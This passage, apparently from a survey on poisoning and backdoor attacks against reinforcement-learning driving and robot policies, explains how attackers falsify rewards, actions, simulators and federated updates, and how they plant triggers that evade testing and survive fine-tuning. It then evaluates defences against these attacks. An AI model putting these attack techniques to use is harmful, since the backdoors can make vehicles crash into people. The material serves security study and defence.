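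They also attacked a simulated vehicle modelled as a point with a position and a velocity. A force pushed it across an empty plane. The learner used 400 recorded steps. The clean policy drove the vehicle to one destination, and the poisoned policy drove it to another, one unit away. The poisoning changed a typical reward of about 5.6 by only about 0.04. The attacker could not induce arbitrary behaviour, because the controller's output had to be a linear function of position and velocity.

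Demontis and colleagues list this as a driving attack that reroutes the car. It is the only poisoning attack without a trigger in their table of driving experiments. The vehicle had no road to follow, no traffic and no neural network, so the experiment is little help in estimating how much false data it would take to reroute a real driving policy.

### Protecting recorded data

When a learner averages its records, every record affects the result. With 100 recorded trips on route A, an attacker can lower the average reward by 4 points by taking 4 points off every trip or 40 points off ten trips. Using the median would defeat the attack on ten trips, but it would also hide rare accidents. Keeping speed behind the slow car earns 1 point nine times in ten, so the median reward is 1 no matter how heavily the crash is penalised.

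*COPA*, a certification method from the same research group as *CROP*, limits the influence of each recording in another way. The developer divides the recordings into groups, trains one policy on each group and has the policies vote on every action. A poisoned recording can corrupt only the policy trained on its group, so it can change at most one vote. If 30 policies vote for braking and 20 for keeping speed, each poisoned recording can reduce the lead of 10 by at most two. Braking still wins after an attacker has poisoned four recordings, whatever they contain, but five could produce a tie.

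The method can also give a lower bound on the return of a whole drive, and its experiments included a simulated motorway. The drawback is that each policy learns from only a fiftieth of the data. Dangerous situations are rare in recorded driving, so some of the 50 policies might be trained without any examples of them.

*Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Banihashem and colleagues, presents a method for finding a policy with guaranteed performance under the true rewards when the observed rewards may be false. The defender assumes that the attacker made the smallest change to the rewards that makes the target policy outperform all others by a certain margin.

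In the route example, suppose the agent sees 8 points for A and 9 for B. If the attacker measures cost by Euclidean length, the cheapest attack lowers A and raises B by the same unknown amount $x$, so the true rewards are $8+x$ and $9-x$. An agent that takes each route half the time earns

$$\tfrac12(8+x) + \tfrac12(9-x) = 8.5$$

whatever $x$ is. The true rewards were 10 and 7, so this is better than the 7 points that the attacker intended, but worse than the 10 that the agent would have earned on A. If nobody has tampered with the rewards, the same caution costs the agent half a point per trip. The guarantee also depends on the attacker being economical. If the defender expects a margin of exactly 1, an attacker who makes B win by 1.5 will not arouse suspicion.

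### Poisoning an agent as it learns

If the agent learns by driving, the attacker has to change rewards as they arrive, and every change takes effort. Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) showed how to reduce this effort over time in *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*. The attacker leaves the rewards for following the target policy alone and changes only the rewards for other actions.

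Suppose the robotaxi makes 1,000 trips, taking route B on 980 of them and route A on only 20, to check whether A has improved. To lower A's reward by 4 points each time, the attacker must change the rewards by 80 points in total. Lowering A's reward by 2 and raising B's by 2 takes 2,000 points of change, because the attacker must alter the reward on every trip. The two options required the same total change when each route had a single record, but the first requires far less against an agent that is still learning.

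The attacker in this work knows the true rewards and transition probabilities but not the learning algorithm. To confirm that the target policy is best by the required margin, the attacker only has to compare it with policies that differ from it in a single state. With nine states and two actions, that takes nine comparisons instead of 511. The team calculated the rewards-only attack for 100 states in 0.6 seconds.

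In simulations with four and nine states, the agents learned to follow the attacker's policy at low cost. One agent kept exploring at a constant rate, so the attacker's average cost levelled off instead of continuing to fall.

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, studied attackers who can change each reward by at most Δ. They considered Q-learning, which keeps a table of action values and updates one entry at each step. Let $g$ be the largest gap in value between the best action and the attacker's action in any state. The attack cannot succeed in the long run if

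$$\Delta < \tfrac12(1-\gamma)\,g$$

and it can succeed if $\Delta > \tfrac12(1+\gamma)\,g$. For the slow car, these thresholds are 0.5 and 9.5. With the same gap but a discount factor of 0.99, the safe threshold would be only 0.05, because a small change repeated at every step adds up over a longer future.

An attack may or may not succeed in the wide range between the two thresholds. In a five-state chain, the thresholds were 0.0069 and 0.132, yet attacks with changes of up to 0.1, below the upper threshold, succeeded. A designer should therefore treat only the lower threshold as a safety limit.

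An attacker who can see the agent's current estimates can mislead it in fewer trips. Suppose route A's true reward is 10, the agent's estimate for it is also 10, and each new estimate is the average of the old estimate and the latest reward. If the attacker takes 4 points off the reward on each trip, the estimate falls to 8, then 7, then 6.5, and the agent switches to route B after three trips. An adaptive attacker takes 8 points off on the first trip, which lowers the estimate to 6, so the agent switches after one.

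In the five-state chain, the best adaptive attack needed 13 steps to impose the attacker's policy when it could change rewards by up to 1 point. A simple non-adaptive attack with a limit of 0.2 needed about 9,400 steps. The comparison is uneven because the adaptive attack's limit was five times as high and equalled the agent's reward for reaching its goal. When the limit was 0.1, the adaptive attacks had no advantage. A fairer test gave both kinds of attack the same generous limit and lengthened the chain from three to twelve states. The time needed grew exponentially with length for non-adaptive attacks and linearly for adaptive ones.

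Based on their lower threshold, Zhang, Ma and colleagues suggest defending the agent by designing rewards so that the best action is much better than the others. This is only partly possible in driving, because two lanes may be almost equally good. A small false reward could then change the agent's choice of lane, though this would do little harm. Multiplying every reward by ten would widen the gaps between actions, but it would not help if the attacker could scale up the false rewards too.

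### Attackers with less information

Most of these attackers know the environment's exact rewards and transitions. *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics* (2020) points out that this knowledge is hard to get in large environments, and proposes an attack on deep reinforcement learning that does not require it. The attack can either teach the agent a policy the attacker chose or make it learn poorly.

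*Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) goes further and assumes an attacker who faces a series of learners and knows neither the environment nor the learning algorithm. According to Demontis and colleagues, the attacker first gathers enough information to estimate the environment, then calculates which rewards to change. The attack provably comes close to the best white-box attack. It requires only that the learners be "no-regret", which means that their average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero. A company that repeatedly retrains its driving policy in the same simulator would give the attacker such a series of learners.

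Simply making an agent perform badly takes less planning. In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) made agents learn low-performing policies by corrupting the rewards at a small share of training steps, without knowing the learning algorithm or the environment's dynamics. The attacked algorithms included DQN, PPO and SAC, which driving researchers also use, but the tasks were standard control problems and simulated robots.

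An even simpler attack, which Demontis and colleagues credit to Majadas and colleagues (2021), occasionally reverses the sign of the reward when the environment reaches a chosen state. Agents that explored less were more resistant. In the slow-car example, if the attacker changes the crash penalty from −100 to +100 with probability $p$, the value of keeping speed becomes $-1 + 20p$, which exceeds the 9 points for braking only when $p$ is above one half. With less frequent flips, braking is still the better action on average, but each false reward temporarily raises the agent's estimate of the value of keeping speed and slows its learning.

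Wang and colleagues (2020) proposed a defence against noisy rewards of this kind. As Demontis and colleagues describe it, the learner estimates how often each true reward turns into each false one, then corrects for the errors. If rewards are +1 or −1 and the attacker flips 20% of them, a true +1 averages $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$, so dividing every observed reward by 0.6 restores the right average.

The accuracy of the correction depends on the accuracy of the estimated flip rate. If an attacker flips 60% of the rewards at one junction but only 2% overall, a learner that uses a single rate would divide every reward by 0.96, and the rewards at that junction would still have the wrong sign on average.

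The survey also describes two defences by Everitt and colleagues (2017). In one, quantilisation, the agent chooses at random among the states with the highest rewards. Suppose one of 100 parking places has a falsified reward far above the rest. An agent that always maximises reward would park there every time, while one that chooses among the top ten would park there only a tenth of the time. The defence fails completely if an attacker can falsify ten places, and the agent gives up some reward even when nobody is attacking.

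The other defence corrects the reward signal using trusted information from outside it. This looks more practical for driving than quantilisation, since a developer could recalculate a sample of rewards from separately stored positions and crash reports. This check would catch the reversed crash penalty, for example, as long as the attacker could not also access those records. The survey identifies only two defences tested on driving. Both address false observations, so they do not include the noise correction or either of Everitt and colleagues' methods.

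### Replaced actions and altered surroundings

An attacker can mislead an agent without changing any reward. In action poisoning, the attacker replaces the agent's chosen action with another, and the agent attributes the result to the action it chose. Demontis and colleagues list two such attacks by Liu and Lai (2021), both of which aim to make the agent learn a policy chosen by the attacker.

Suppose the attacker swaps braking and keeping speed on 60% of attempts behind the slow car. Braking then appears to be worth $0.4 \times 9 + 0.6 \times (-1) = 3$, and keeping speed 5. The agent learns to keep its speed even though every reward it received was genuine.

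This attacker has less freedom than one who falsifies rewards, because it cannot make an action look worse than the worst action available. If the attacker interfered only with braking, it could at best make braking look as bad as keeping speed. If a third, more dangerous action were available, such as accelerating, the attacker could make braking look worse than keeping speed.

The action-robust methods of Tessler and Tan prepare a policy for disturbances but do not check whether its experience is false. Measuring what the steering and brakes did, and training on that action instead of the requested one, would protect the policy more directly. In the example, the agent would then learn the correct values from the same drives.

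The attacker can also change what happens after an action. If the attacker altered the simulator so that the car never hit the slow vehicle, keeping speed would be worth 10 and braking 9, so the agent would learn to keep its speed. To make keeping speed worth over 1 point more than braking, the attacker would also have to make braking lead to a worse outcome.

Rakhsha and colleagues found such a limit in their four-state task, where changing only the transitions could not give the target policy a margin above 0.75. Attacks that changed rewards worked at every margin tested. Attacking both together could require much smaller changes than attacking either alone, but calculating the joint attack for 100 states took 273 seconds instead of 0.6.

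*Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) considers an attacker who influences training through the policy of another agent. In traffic, this could be a driver who keeps misbehaving around a car that is still learning. The survey lists no tested defence for an agent whose environment an attacker has altered to teach it a chosen policy. To check whether an attacker has removed crashes from the simulation, a developer could compare how often a manoeuvre ends badly there and in recorded driving, provided the attacker has not altered the recordings too.

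False observations can also spoil training, and the survey by Demontis and colleagues describes two defences against them. Havens and colleagues detect an attack from changes in how much better or worse actions turn out than expected, and switch to a separate policy while the attack lasts. Han and colleagues look for a correction that cancels the attacker's change. The survey's driving experiments include neither defence.

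### Tasks that resist cheap poisoning

Some tasks resist reward poisoning even if the learner has no special defence. In *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026) worked out exactly when this happens in linear Markov decision processes. In such a process, the reward is a weighted sum of features of the state and action, $r = \phi(s,a)\cdot\theta$, and the transition probabilities are also linear in the features.

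They call a task attackable if the attacker can make any no-regret learner follow the target policy in almost all episodes, at a total cost that grows more slowly than the number of episodes. To test for this, one looks for false weights $\theta'$ that give the target policy the largest possible margin $m$:

$$\max_{\theta',\,m}\ m \quad \text{subject to} \quad \begin{cases} Q'(s,\pi^\dagger(s)) \ge Q'(s,a) + m & \text{for all } a \neq \pi^\dagger(s) \\ \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\cdot\theta' = \phi(s,\pi^\dagger(s))\cdot\theta \\ \lVert\theta'\rVert \le \sqrt{d} \end{cases}$$

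The first two conditions apply in every state that the target policy visits. Here $d$ is the number of features, and each step of an episode has its own weights. The task is attackable if and only if the largest $m$ is positive.

The second condition keeps the target policy's own rewards unchanged, as in the version of the route attack that lowers only A's reward. If routes A and B have separate features, the attacker can lower A to 6 without affecting B, which gives a margin of 1. But if the learner describes both routes by a single feature, with a value of 1.0 for A and 0.7 for B, and the true weight is 10, then leaving B at 7 forces the weight to stay at 10. A therefore stays at 10, and the margin is −3.

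The attacker could still make B win by changing the weight to −10, which makes A worth −10 and B −7, but would then have to change B's reward by 14 points on every trip for as long as the agent keeps learning. "Robust" in this theorem therefore means that the attacker must keep making substantial changes to the rewards, and an attacker who can do so may still succeed.

The attack itself proves one half of the result. If the margin is positive, the attacker uses the false weights to set the reward whenever the agent departs from the target policy. A no-regret learner departs less and less often, so the amount of poisoning per episode shrinks towards zero. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove the other half by contradiction. They assume that an attack with this little poisoning succeeds against one particular standard learner even though the largest possible margin is not positive. The learner's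 own estimates would then supply weights that satisfy the conditions with a margin above that maximum, which is impossible.

They also describe an attacker who must first estimate the environment. Under several further assumptions, the total cost of the attack grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ over $T$ episodes, so training for 16 times as many episodes roughly halves the cost per episode.

The team tested the theorem on three simulated control tasks: a running robot, a pendulum and a car that has to swing back and forth to climb a hill. These tasks are not linear, so the researchers first trained a network to produce features that made them approximately linear. The attack imposed the target policy in 97% to 100% of the cases where the test predicted it would work, and failed in 88% to 93% of the cases where the test predicted resistance.

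Each training run produced different features, so the prediction could differ between two versions of the same task. Resistance to poisoning therefore depends on both the task and how the learner represents it, and a result for the features may not hold for the original environment. None of the tests involved traffic, and a driving network changes its features as it learns, so a developer cannot yet use this test to show that a driving policy is safe from poisoning.

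### Malicious participants in shared training

In federated reinforcement learning, many cars train a policy together without sharing their driving data. A server sends them the current policy, each car calculates an update to it from its own experience, and the server combines the updates. A malicious participant can send a false update directly, without having to find false rewards that would produce it.

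*Securing Autonomous Vehicle Systems via Twin-Aware Federated Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a simulated motorway. Without an attack, all four ways of combining the updates produced policies that avoided every collision. The table gives the percentage of runs without a collision. The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values, and Krum selects the update closest to its neighbours.

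| Attack | Average | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| FTI | 12.5 | 14.0 | 8.4 | 11.0 |
| MinSum | 10.3 | 13.8 | 100.0 | 9.5 |
| Adaptive | 14.5 | 11.5 | 7.1 | 13.7 |

A car trained alone avoided collisions in 89.5% of runs, so joining a poisoned group was far worse than not sharing. The trimmed mean defeated the MinSum attack completely but gave the worst result of all against the adaptive attack, so one successful test is not enough to show that a defence works.

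The median, the trimmed mean and Krum are meant to resist false updates. They work less well in reinforcement learning because honest cars meet different traffic and send very different updates, which makes a false one harder to detect. Suppose four honest cars send 1, 2, 3 and 4. An attacker who sends 100 raises the average from 2.5 to 22 but moves the median only to 3. If the attacker sends 1 instead, the update looks like an honest car's but still lowers the median to 2. Such small shifts can add up over many rounds.

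The SecApp defence filters out updates that differ from the majority, selects a central one and combines only those close to it. It also uses information from earlier rounds and trains the cars in varied simulated worlds, which expose them to rare situations. Zhang, Fang and colleagues report that SecApp outperformed existing defences across thirteen attacks, including an adaptive one. The attacker in these tests knows the rule for combining updates and can see every car's update. SecApp is one of the few defences against poisoning that have been tested on driving, though only in simulation.

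They also prove that training with SecApp converges under attack to a point where small adjustments to the policy no longer improve the expected return. The policy at that point may still be poor, so the proof does not establish a limit on the number of crashes.

The filter compares each update with the majority, so it needs most participants to be honest. One car with several digital certificates could pose as several participants, as the colluding cars did at the traffic signals. If the server accepted updates from unverified cars, it could then treat the attacker's updates as normal and discard the honest ones.

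## Hidden backdoors and attempts to remove them

An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the policy to pass its tests and misbehave only when the trigger appears.

### Two aims at once

To see why testing can miss a backdoor, add a third input to the braking example. Let $t$ be 1 when the car ahead carries a certain sticker and 0 otherwise:

$$f(d,v,t) = 0.5 - 4d + 3v - 5t$$

This policy behaves as before unless the sticker is present. The margin in favour of braking is then at most $0.5 + 3 - 5 = -1.5$, so the car never brakes, however short the gap. A developer could run a million test drives without the sticker and find nothing wrong. In a real network the backdoor is spread over many weights, so nobody can find it just by reading them, as we can here.

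Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, write the attacker's aims as two quantities. Let $\delta(s)$ be the state $s$ with the trigger added, $a^\dagger$ the action the attacker wants, $\pi$ a clean policy and $\pi'$ the backdoored one. The attacker tries to

$$\text{maximise}\ \ \mathbb{E}_s\big[\pi'(a^\dagger \mid \delta(s))\big] \qquad \text{and minimise}\ \ \mathbb{E}_s\big[\,|V^{\pi'}(s) - V^{\pi}(s)|\,\big]$$

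The expression on the left is the attack success rate. It counts actions rather than crashes, so a car that obeys the command "accelerate" on an empty road counts as a success even though it causes no harm. The expression on the right measures how much normal driving has changed. The two aims conflict because a strong response to the trigger can also occur in situations that merely resemble the trigger.

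A backdoor can cause harm without lowering the agent's reward. *PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attacks an agent that has to maximise its reward while keeping a separate safety cost below a limit. The attacker wants the agent to exceed the cost limit when the trigger appears while earning at least as much reward as usual, like a car that cuts through a hazard to arrive sooner. The attacker prepares one safe policy and one reckless policy. In triggered states, training pushes the backdoored policy towards the reckless action and away from the safe one, and in all other states it does the reverse. The attacker either trains the agent for the user or publishes a finished policy for download.

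### Paying the agent to obey

An attacker with less control can plant a backdoor by changing rewards. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019) added a trigger to a few of the observations during training and changed the rewards that followed, so that the target action received a high reward whenever the trigger was present. Poisoning as little as 0.025% of the training data, or 2,500 steps in a run of ten million, was enough. The agents behaved almost exactly like clean ones until the trigger appeared, and then their performance collapsed.

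A fixed bonus does not always work, because the agent learns to maximise future rewards as well as the immediate one. Take the open road from the first example, which is worth 10 points with a discount factor of 0.9. Suppose the trigger is a billboard and the attacker wants the car to leave the road, which ends the run. At the triggered step, the attacker replaces the normal reward with 1 point for leaving the road and 0 for staying on it. Leaving is then worth 1 point in total, while staying is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ points from later steps, so the car stays on the road. The bonus would have to exceed 9 points, or 99 with a discount factor of 0.99, and such a reward would stand out among steps that normally earn 1.

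The attack in *SleeperNets* (2024) adjusts the false reward to the situation. The attacker waits until a run is over, works out what the agent earned after the triggered step, and subtracts it:

$$r' = c\,\mathbb{1}[a = a^\dagger] - \alpha\gamma V(s')$$

The first term is a bonus of $c$ for obeying, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the later value $V(s')$ the attacker removes. With $\alpha = 1$, ignoring the billboard earns $-9$ now and 9 later, for a total of zero, so any positive bonus is enough to make obeying the better choice. In a motorway-merging task, the poisoned agents kept about 99% of their normal return.

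This attacker needs to read and rewrite the steps stored on the training computer. Rathbun and colleagues say this would often require malware with access to the computer's memory. The false rewards can also be easy to notice. In the example, a step that should earn 1 point earns −9, so a check on the range of rewards could catch it.

The older method, by Kiourti and colleagues, is also slightly weaker in practice. Rathbun and colleagues put triggers into 0.3% of the training steps in four Atari games. The trigger worked every time on agents poisoned with the adjusted reward, and 88% to 99% of the time on agents poisoned with the older method. A single wrong move probably does little harm in most situations in these games, so a fixed bonus can usually outweigh the harm.

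Success also depends on the design of the trigger. In *TooBadRL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) optimised the trigger's timing, location and value on nine standard control tasks, none of which involved road traffic. They added the trigger only after the agent had stopped improving, since an agent that met triggers from the start might never learn its task. They placed it in the input that most influenced the policy and used gradients to find the value that worked best there. For a hopping robot, a score combining normal performance and attack success, with a maximum of 1, was 0.98 with the optimised value, 0.41 with the input's highest observed value, and 0.16 with a random one. A developer who tests a crude trigger and sees it fail therefore has little reassurance that an optimised one would fail too. But when Li and colleagues added noise of up to 0.1 to the trigger's value while optimising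 it, the score dropped to around 0.2 or lower in several tasks, so a trigger this precise might not work with real sensors.

### Two passing cars

On a road, the attacker has to create the trigger physically because they cannot enter values directly into the car's inputs. The positions and speeds of nearby cars triggered the backdoor that Wang and colleagues put in the traffic-jam controller, but the attacker had to retrain the controller directly. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker who can only edit recorded driving data can create a similar backdoor.

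One backdoor attack uses the simulator MetaDrive, in which the agent receives a list of 259 numbers describing its own motion, its route and the distances to surrounding objects. One of its triggers is two cars passing the ego vehicle at once, one on each side. The attacker describes this manoeuvre as a rule, such as "each car must enter this area within this period". A program varies the attacking cars' starting positions and speeds until their simulated drives satisfy the rule. The attacker then adds these drives to the training data, changes the ego vehicle's recorded action to a sudden left turn, and assigns that action a reward equal to half the maximum final reward.

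The table gives results for the easiest of three tasks, using agents trained with an offline algorithm called COptiDICE on data that was 10% poisoned. A failure means the car did not reach its destination. No agent in the table failed when no trigger was present.

| Trigger | Return without trigger | Return with trigger | Failures with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None planted | 388 | – | – |
| Two cars pass together | 368 | 8 | 100% |
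| One passes, another overtakes | 360 | 15 | 100% |
| One brakes, another overtakes | 385 | 131 | 90% |

At first the backdoor was too easy to set off. An agent poisoned only with the double pass also turned left when a single car went by, and it failed in every run that contained such a near miss. Chen and colleagues eliminated these failures by adding an equal number of recordings of near misses in which the ego vehicle drove correctly. With these additions, the attacker's data makes up close to a fifth of the training data.

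The attacker Chen and colleagues have in mind is a company that labels recordings for a carmaker, such as Scale AI, which is credited with labelling the public datasets nuScenes and PandaSet. But the attack requires supplying new drives and deciding how the car in them steered, which a labeller does not normally do. A firm that sells recorded or simulated driving is a more plausible attacker.

The trigger can also occur by accident in normal traffic. In recordings of American traffic, Chen and colleagues found that 0.13% of passing manoeuvres matched the double pass. A car that is passed ten times an hour would meet the trigger about once in 77 hours, and 1,000 such cars driving at the same time would meet it about 13 times an hour. This would endanger passengers without any action by the attacker, but it also gives the developer a chance to find the backdoor by testing. If passes are independent,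 a test with about 2,300 of them has a 95% chance of including the trigger. A trigger that never occurs in normal traffic, such as an odd object, would be much harder to find this way.

### A simulator that plants the backdoor

All the attacks on rewards assume that the attacker can access them. But many simulators only receive an action and return the next state, and the developer's own program calculates the reward. Rathbun and colleagues show that whoever writes such a simulator can still plant a backdoor by changing what happens after an action, an attack they call Daze.

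In the slow-car example, suppose the attacker wants the car to keep its speed when the trigger appears. The simulator occasionally adds the trigger to the scene and waits for the agent's choice.

- If the agent keeps its speed, the simulator does not carry out the action. It removes the trigger and shows the same scene again, so the agent can brake as usual. That is worth 9 points, or 8.1 after discounting for the wasted step.
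- If the agent brakes at once, the simulator carries out a random action instead. Since braking is worth 9 and keeping speed −1, the average is 4.

The agent learns to keep its speed when it sees the trigger, even though every reward is genuine. On a real road, nothing cancels the action, so the vehicle keeps driving towards the car ahead.

When the agent chooses an exact speed or steering angle, the simulator makes the punishment fit the error. The agent loses control for

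$$\big\lceil k\,\lVert a - a^\dagger \rVert_\infty \big\rceil$$

steps, where the double bars stand for the largest difference in any part of the action. With $k = 8$ and a difference of 0.5, that is four steps of random actions. The agent can therefore approach the target action gradually, because each improvement shortens the punishment. On the hopping robot, raising $k$ from 1 to 8 increased the success rate from 40% to 92%.

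Rathbun and colleagues proved that the best policy in the poisoned simulator always obeys the trigger and is also the best policy in the clean simulator. The proof assumes that random actions are worse than sensible ones, which is true of almost any driving task. But the experiments matter more than the proof, because it applies to perfect policies and training only approximates them.

In one task, a small wheeled robot has to wait for another to clear an intersection before crossing, and the trigger makes it accelerate. In the other, a robot carries a ball on a plate to a table, and the trigger makes it spin to the left. Both robots see through a depth camera. The simulator added the trigger to 1% of training steps. The results in the table are from simulation, where success means that every part of the action was within 0.2 of the target.

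| Attack | Intersection: success | Intersection: normal return | Waiter: success | Waiter: normal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 238.4 | – | 441.3 |
| Daze | 92.3% | 226.7 | 93.2% | 392.7 |
| TrojDRL | 65.5% | 223.8 | 5.4% | 375.4 |
| SleeperNets | 99.8% | 158.6 | 74.5% | 404.3 |

At the intersection, the backdoor reduced the agent's normal return by 5%, which a developer could easily mistake for ordinary variation between training runs. It reduced the waiter's return by 11%.

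The comparison with the two older attacks is less informative. Both were designed for agents that choose from a list of actions, and Rathbun and colleagues made their own versions for agents that set exact speeds. SleeperNets' average return at the intersection was low, but returns varied enormously between training runs, so a few failed runs may explain the low average. On the Atari games, which do have a list of actions, Daze succeeded 98% to nearly 100% of the time, slightly less often than SleeperNets. More importantly, Daze needs no access to the rewards, unlike SleeperNets.

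The team then moved the poisoned policies onto real robots and hung a plus-shaped piece of foam from the ceiling as the trigger. The robot at the intersection waited for the other robot to pass when the foam was absent, but drove into that robot when the foam was present. Rathbun and colleagues believe this was the first backdoor in a reinforcement-learning policy to work on a physical robot. They document it with videos and with speeds recorded in two runs, so the 92.3% applies only to the simulator. They had also built the simulated room to match the real one closely.

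### Printed patches and vanishing riders

In a real scene, the look of a printed patch changes with the light, and the accompanying lidar readings also vary, in ways that an attacker cannot control. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of this variation on another small robot, which used a camera and lidar to reach a goal without hitting anything. With a patch on the floor as the trigger, three older attacks, including those of *TrojDRL* and *SleeperNets*, made the robot do what the attacker wanted in only 21% to 57% of trials.

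Huang and colleagues did better by training the policy on many versions of the patch instead of one. They generated the patches with a diffusion model, which turns random noise into images, and varied their size and brightness and covered parts of them. They inserted the patches only at the 5% of steps that had the most influence on learning. The attack worked in 83.5% of trials, compared with 43.4% for a single fixed patch. When no patch was present, the robot still reached its goal in 89.1% of trials, compared with 91.1% for a robot without the backdoor.

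In some trials the robot drove straight into an obstacle although its lidar was working normally. A second sensor offers little protection if one network combines both signals, because the attacker can train the network to ignore the second. The attack requires control of the training program, which a contractor hired to train the policy would have. Huang and colleagues describe an attacker who can alter only a small part of the training data, but their algorithm also updates the policy on the triggered images with a separate objective.

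Backdoors can also enter through a model that predicts traffic. In *BadDreamer*, Shuai, Xie and Zeng (2026) attacked a video world model, a network that predicts the next four camera frames from the previous four. A separate module uses the prediction to plan the car's path. They inserted an approaching delivery rider in yellow into the first four frames of some training clips but left the next four without a rider, so the model learned to predict that such riders would disappear.

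With 5% of the clips poisoned, the rider vanished from 92.5% of the predictions. In 86.2% of cases, the rider vanished and the planned path also continued towards the rider, compared with 12.5% for a clean model. The planning module was trained only on clean data. The paper lists 28 validation clips with the trigger, but none of these percentages corresponds to a whole number of clips out of 28, so it is unclear how many clips they are based on.

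Other objects sometimes triggered the backdoor too. A rider in blue led to the same double failure in 24.6% of cases and a yellow bicycle in 31.4%, so a tester who checked how the model handled ordinary cyclists might notice the problem.

This is not yet an attack on a reinforcement-learning agent, because the planning module learned by imitation and the car never drove along the paths it planned. A reinforcement-learning agent could be exposed if it plans with predictions of this kind, as model-based agents do, or if a developer trains it in such a world model as a simulator. In the second case, the agent would never receive the penalty for hitting a yellow rider.

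### Filtering the trigger out of the observation

Bharti and colleagues proposed a defence in 2022 that filters the policy's inputs without changing the policy. The developer collects observations from an environment without triggers, finds the main patterns in how they vary, and removes everything else from each new observation. The remaining patterns form what they call a safe subspace. In the sticker example, $t$ is 0 in every clean observation, so the filter always sets it to 0 and the car brakes.

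The filter works only if the trigger lies outside the normal patterns. The positions of passing cars vary constantly in clean traffic, so a filter that removed them would also remove information the policy needs to drive. Li and colleagues tested the filter against their optimised triggers, which give an unusual value to an input the policy normally relies on. The filter reduced the combined attack score by less than 6%.

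Other methods try to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse, developed for image classifiers, takes each possible answer and looks for the smallest change that makes a network give that answer to every input. If one answer needs a much smaller change than the others, the network may have a backdoor. Li and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on poisoned agents in four tasks, and it found no trigger in any of them. Kiourti and colleagues had reported in 2019 that defences designed for classifiers did not work on their agents.

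BIRD, designed for reinforcement learning, also reconstructs a trigger from the policy and then retrains the agent to ignore it. According to Rathbun and colleagues, later work showed that attackers can defeat both BIRD and the safe subspace with triggers designed to evade them. Chen and colleagues say that BIRD assumes a fixed patch and so does not apply to moving cars. They did not test this, but their judgement carries some weight because four of them helped to develop BIRD.

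Detectors that look for falsified observations have a different problem when the trigger is two cars passing together. The cars are really there and each frame follows naturally from the last, so checking for consistency between frames would not reveal the trigger.

### Retraining and cleaning the data

If a developer suspects that a downloaded policy has a backdoor, training it further on clean data may not remove the backdoor. In the sticker example, the policy contains the term $-wt$, where $w$ is the weight on the sticker. The gradient with respect to $w$ is proportional to $t$, which is zero in every clean example, so clean training can change the rest of the policy but leaves $w$ unchanged. In a real network, the backdoor shares weights with normal behaviour, so clean training may damage the backdoor by accident.

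An attacker can make such accidents less likely. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied large networks that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. Users typically download one and fine-tune it for their own tasks. They found that fine-tuning changed the parts that process images and language 100 to 1,000 times less than the part that produces the movements, so they planted the backdoor only in the stable parts.

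After fine-tuning on clean data, the attack still succeeded 91.0% of the time in simulation and 79.8% of the time with a real robot arm. An older backdoor without this precaution succeeded 38.8% and 36.6% of the time. Fine-tuning therefore had little effect on the newer backdoor and only weakened the older one. These robots did not drive and were not trained by reinforcement learning. The result is still a warning to anyone who builds a driving policy on a vision network from an outside supplier, since fine-tuning may leave most of that network almost unchanged.

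Developers can also try to clean the data before or during training. Chen and colleagues tested two such defences against the double pass. One replaces each recorded action with the average of that action and its neighbours. If a car is accelerating at 0.3 on a scale from −1 to 1 and the attacker inserts a single full brake (−1), the three actions 0.3, −1 and 0.3 average −0.13. The agent then learns to slow down gently instead of making an emergency stop.

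In the easy task, smoothing cut failures from 100% to 21% when the attacker wanted the car to brake, but the car still failed every time when the attacker wanted a left turn. Chen and colleagues suggest that smoothing cannot handle turns well enough because they involve both speed and steering. Another possible reason is that a weakened brake command only delays the car slightly, while a weakened turn can still take it off the road. Smoothing also softens genuine emergency braking in the data, so a developer who used it would have to check that the car could still stop quickly.

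The other defence limits how much any one example can influence the network by shortening unusually long gradients to a fixed length and adding random noise. The car still failed in every run, for both braking and turning. Chen and colleagues found that the poisoned examples did not produce unusually long gradients, so there was little to shorten. With a tenth of the data poisoned, many small updates in the same direction also add up, even when each one is limited.

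They did not test the simpler check of recalculating the rewards. MetaDrive rewards progress along the road and deducts 10 points for leaving it, so a large positive reward for a sudden swerve would not match the recorded positions. With correct rewards, a reinforcement-learning agent would have a reason to avoid the swerve. The check would not protect an agent that learns by imitation, because imitation learning does not use rewards. When Chen and colleagues poisoned such an agent, it failed in 90% of runs with the trigger and 33% of runs without it.

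### When there is no clean data

The safe subspace, BIRD and clean fine-tuning all need data that the attacker has not touched. A developer who trains in a malicious simulator may have none, because every observation comes from the attacker's program. In February 2026, Rathbun and colleagues wrote that no existing defence could be applied directly to their attack.

A second simulator from an independent supplier would provide clean observations, but they may differ too much from the first simulator's to serve as a reference. Running the policy in the second simulator would not expose the backdoor either, because the trigger would never appear there. Training a new policy there from scratch would be more useful. The developer could then show both policies the same recorded scenes, including those from the first simulator that contain the trigger, and look for scenes where the policies choose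 very different actions. Policies without backdoors can also differ in this way, so someone would have to examine each case.

A developer can also check the simulator for signs of tampering. Daze ignores or replaces the agent's actions, so the requested action and the resulting movement don't match. In the intersection task, the simulator showed the trigger at 1% of steps and took control away at another 2.3%, which adds up to about 66,000 mismatches over two million training steps.

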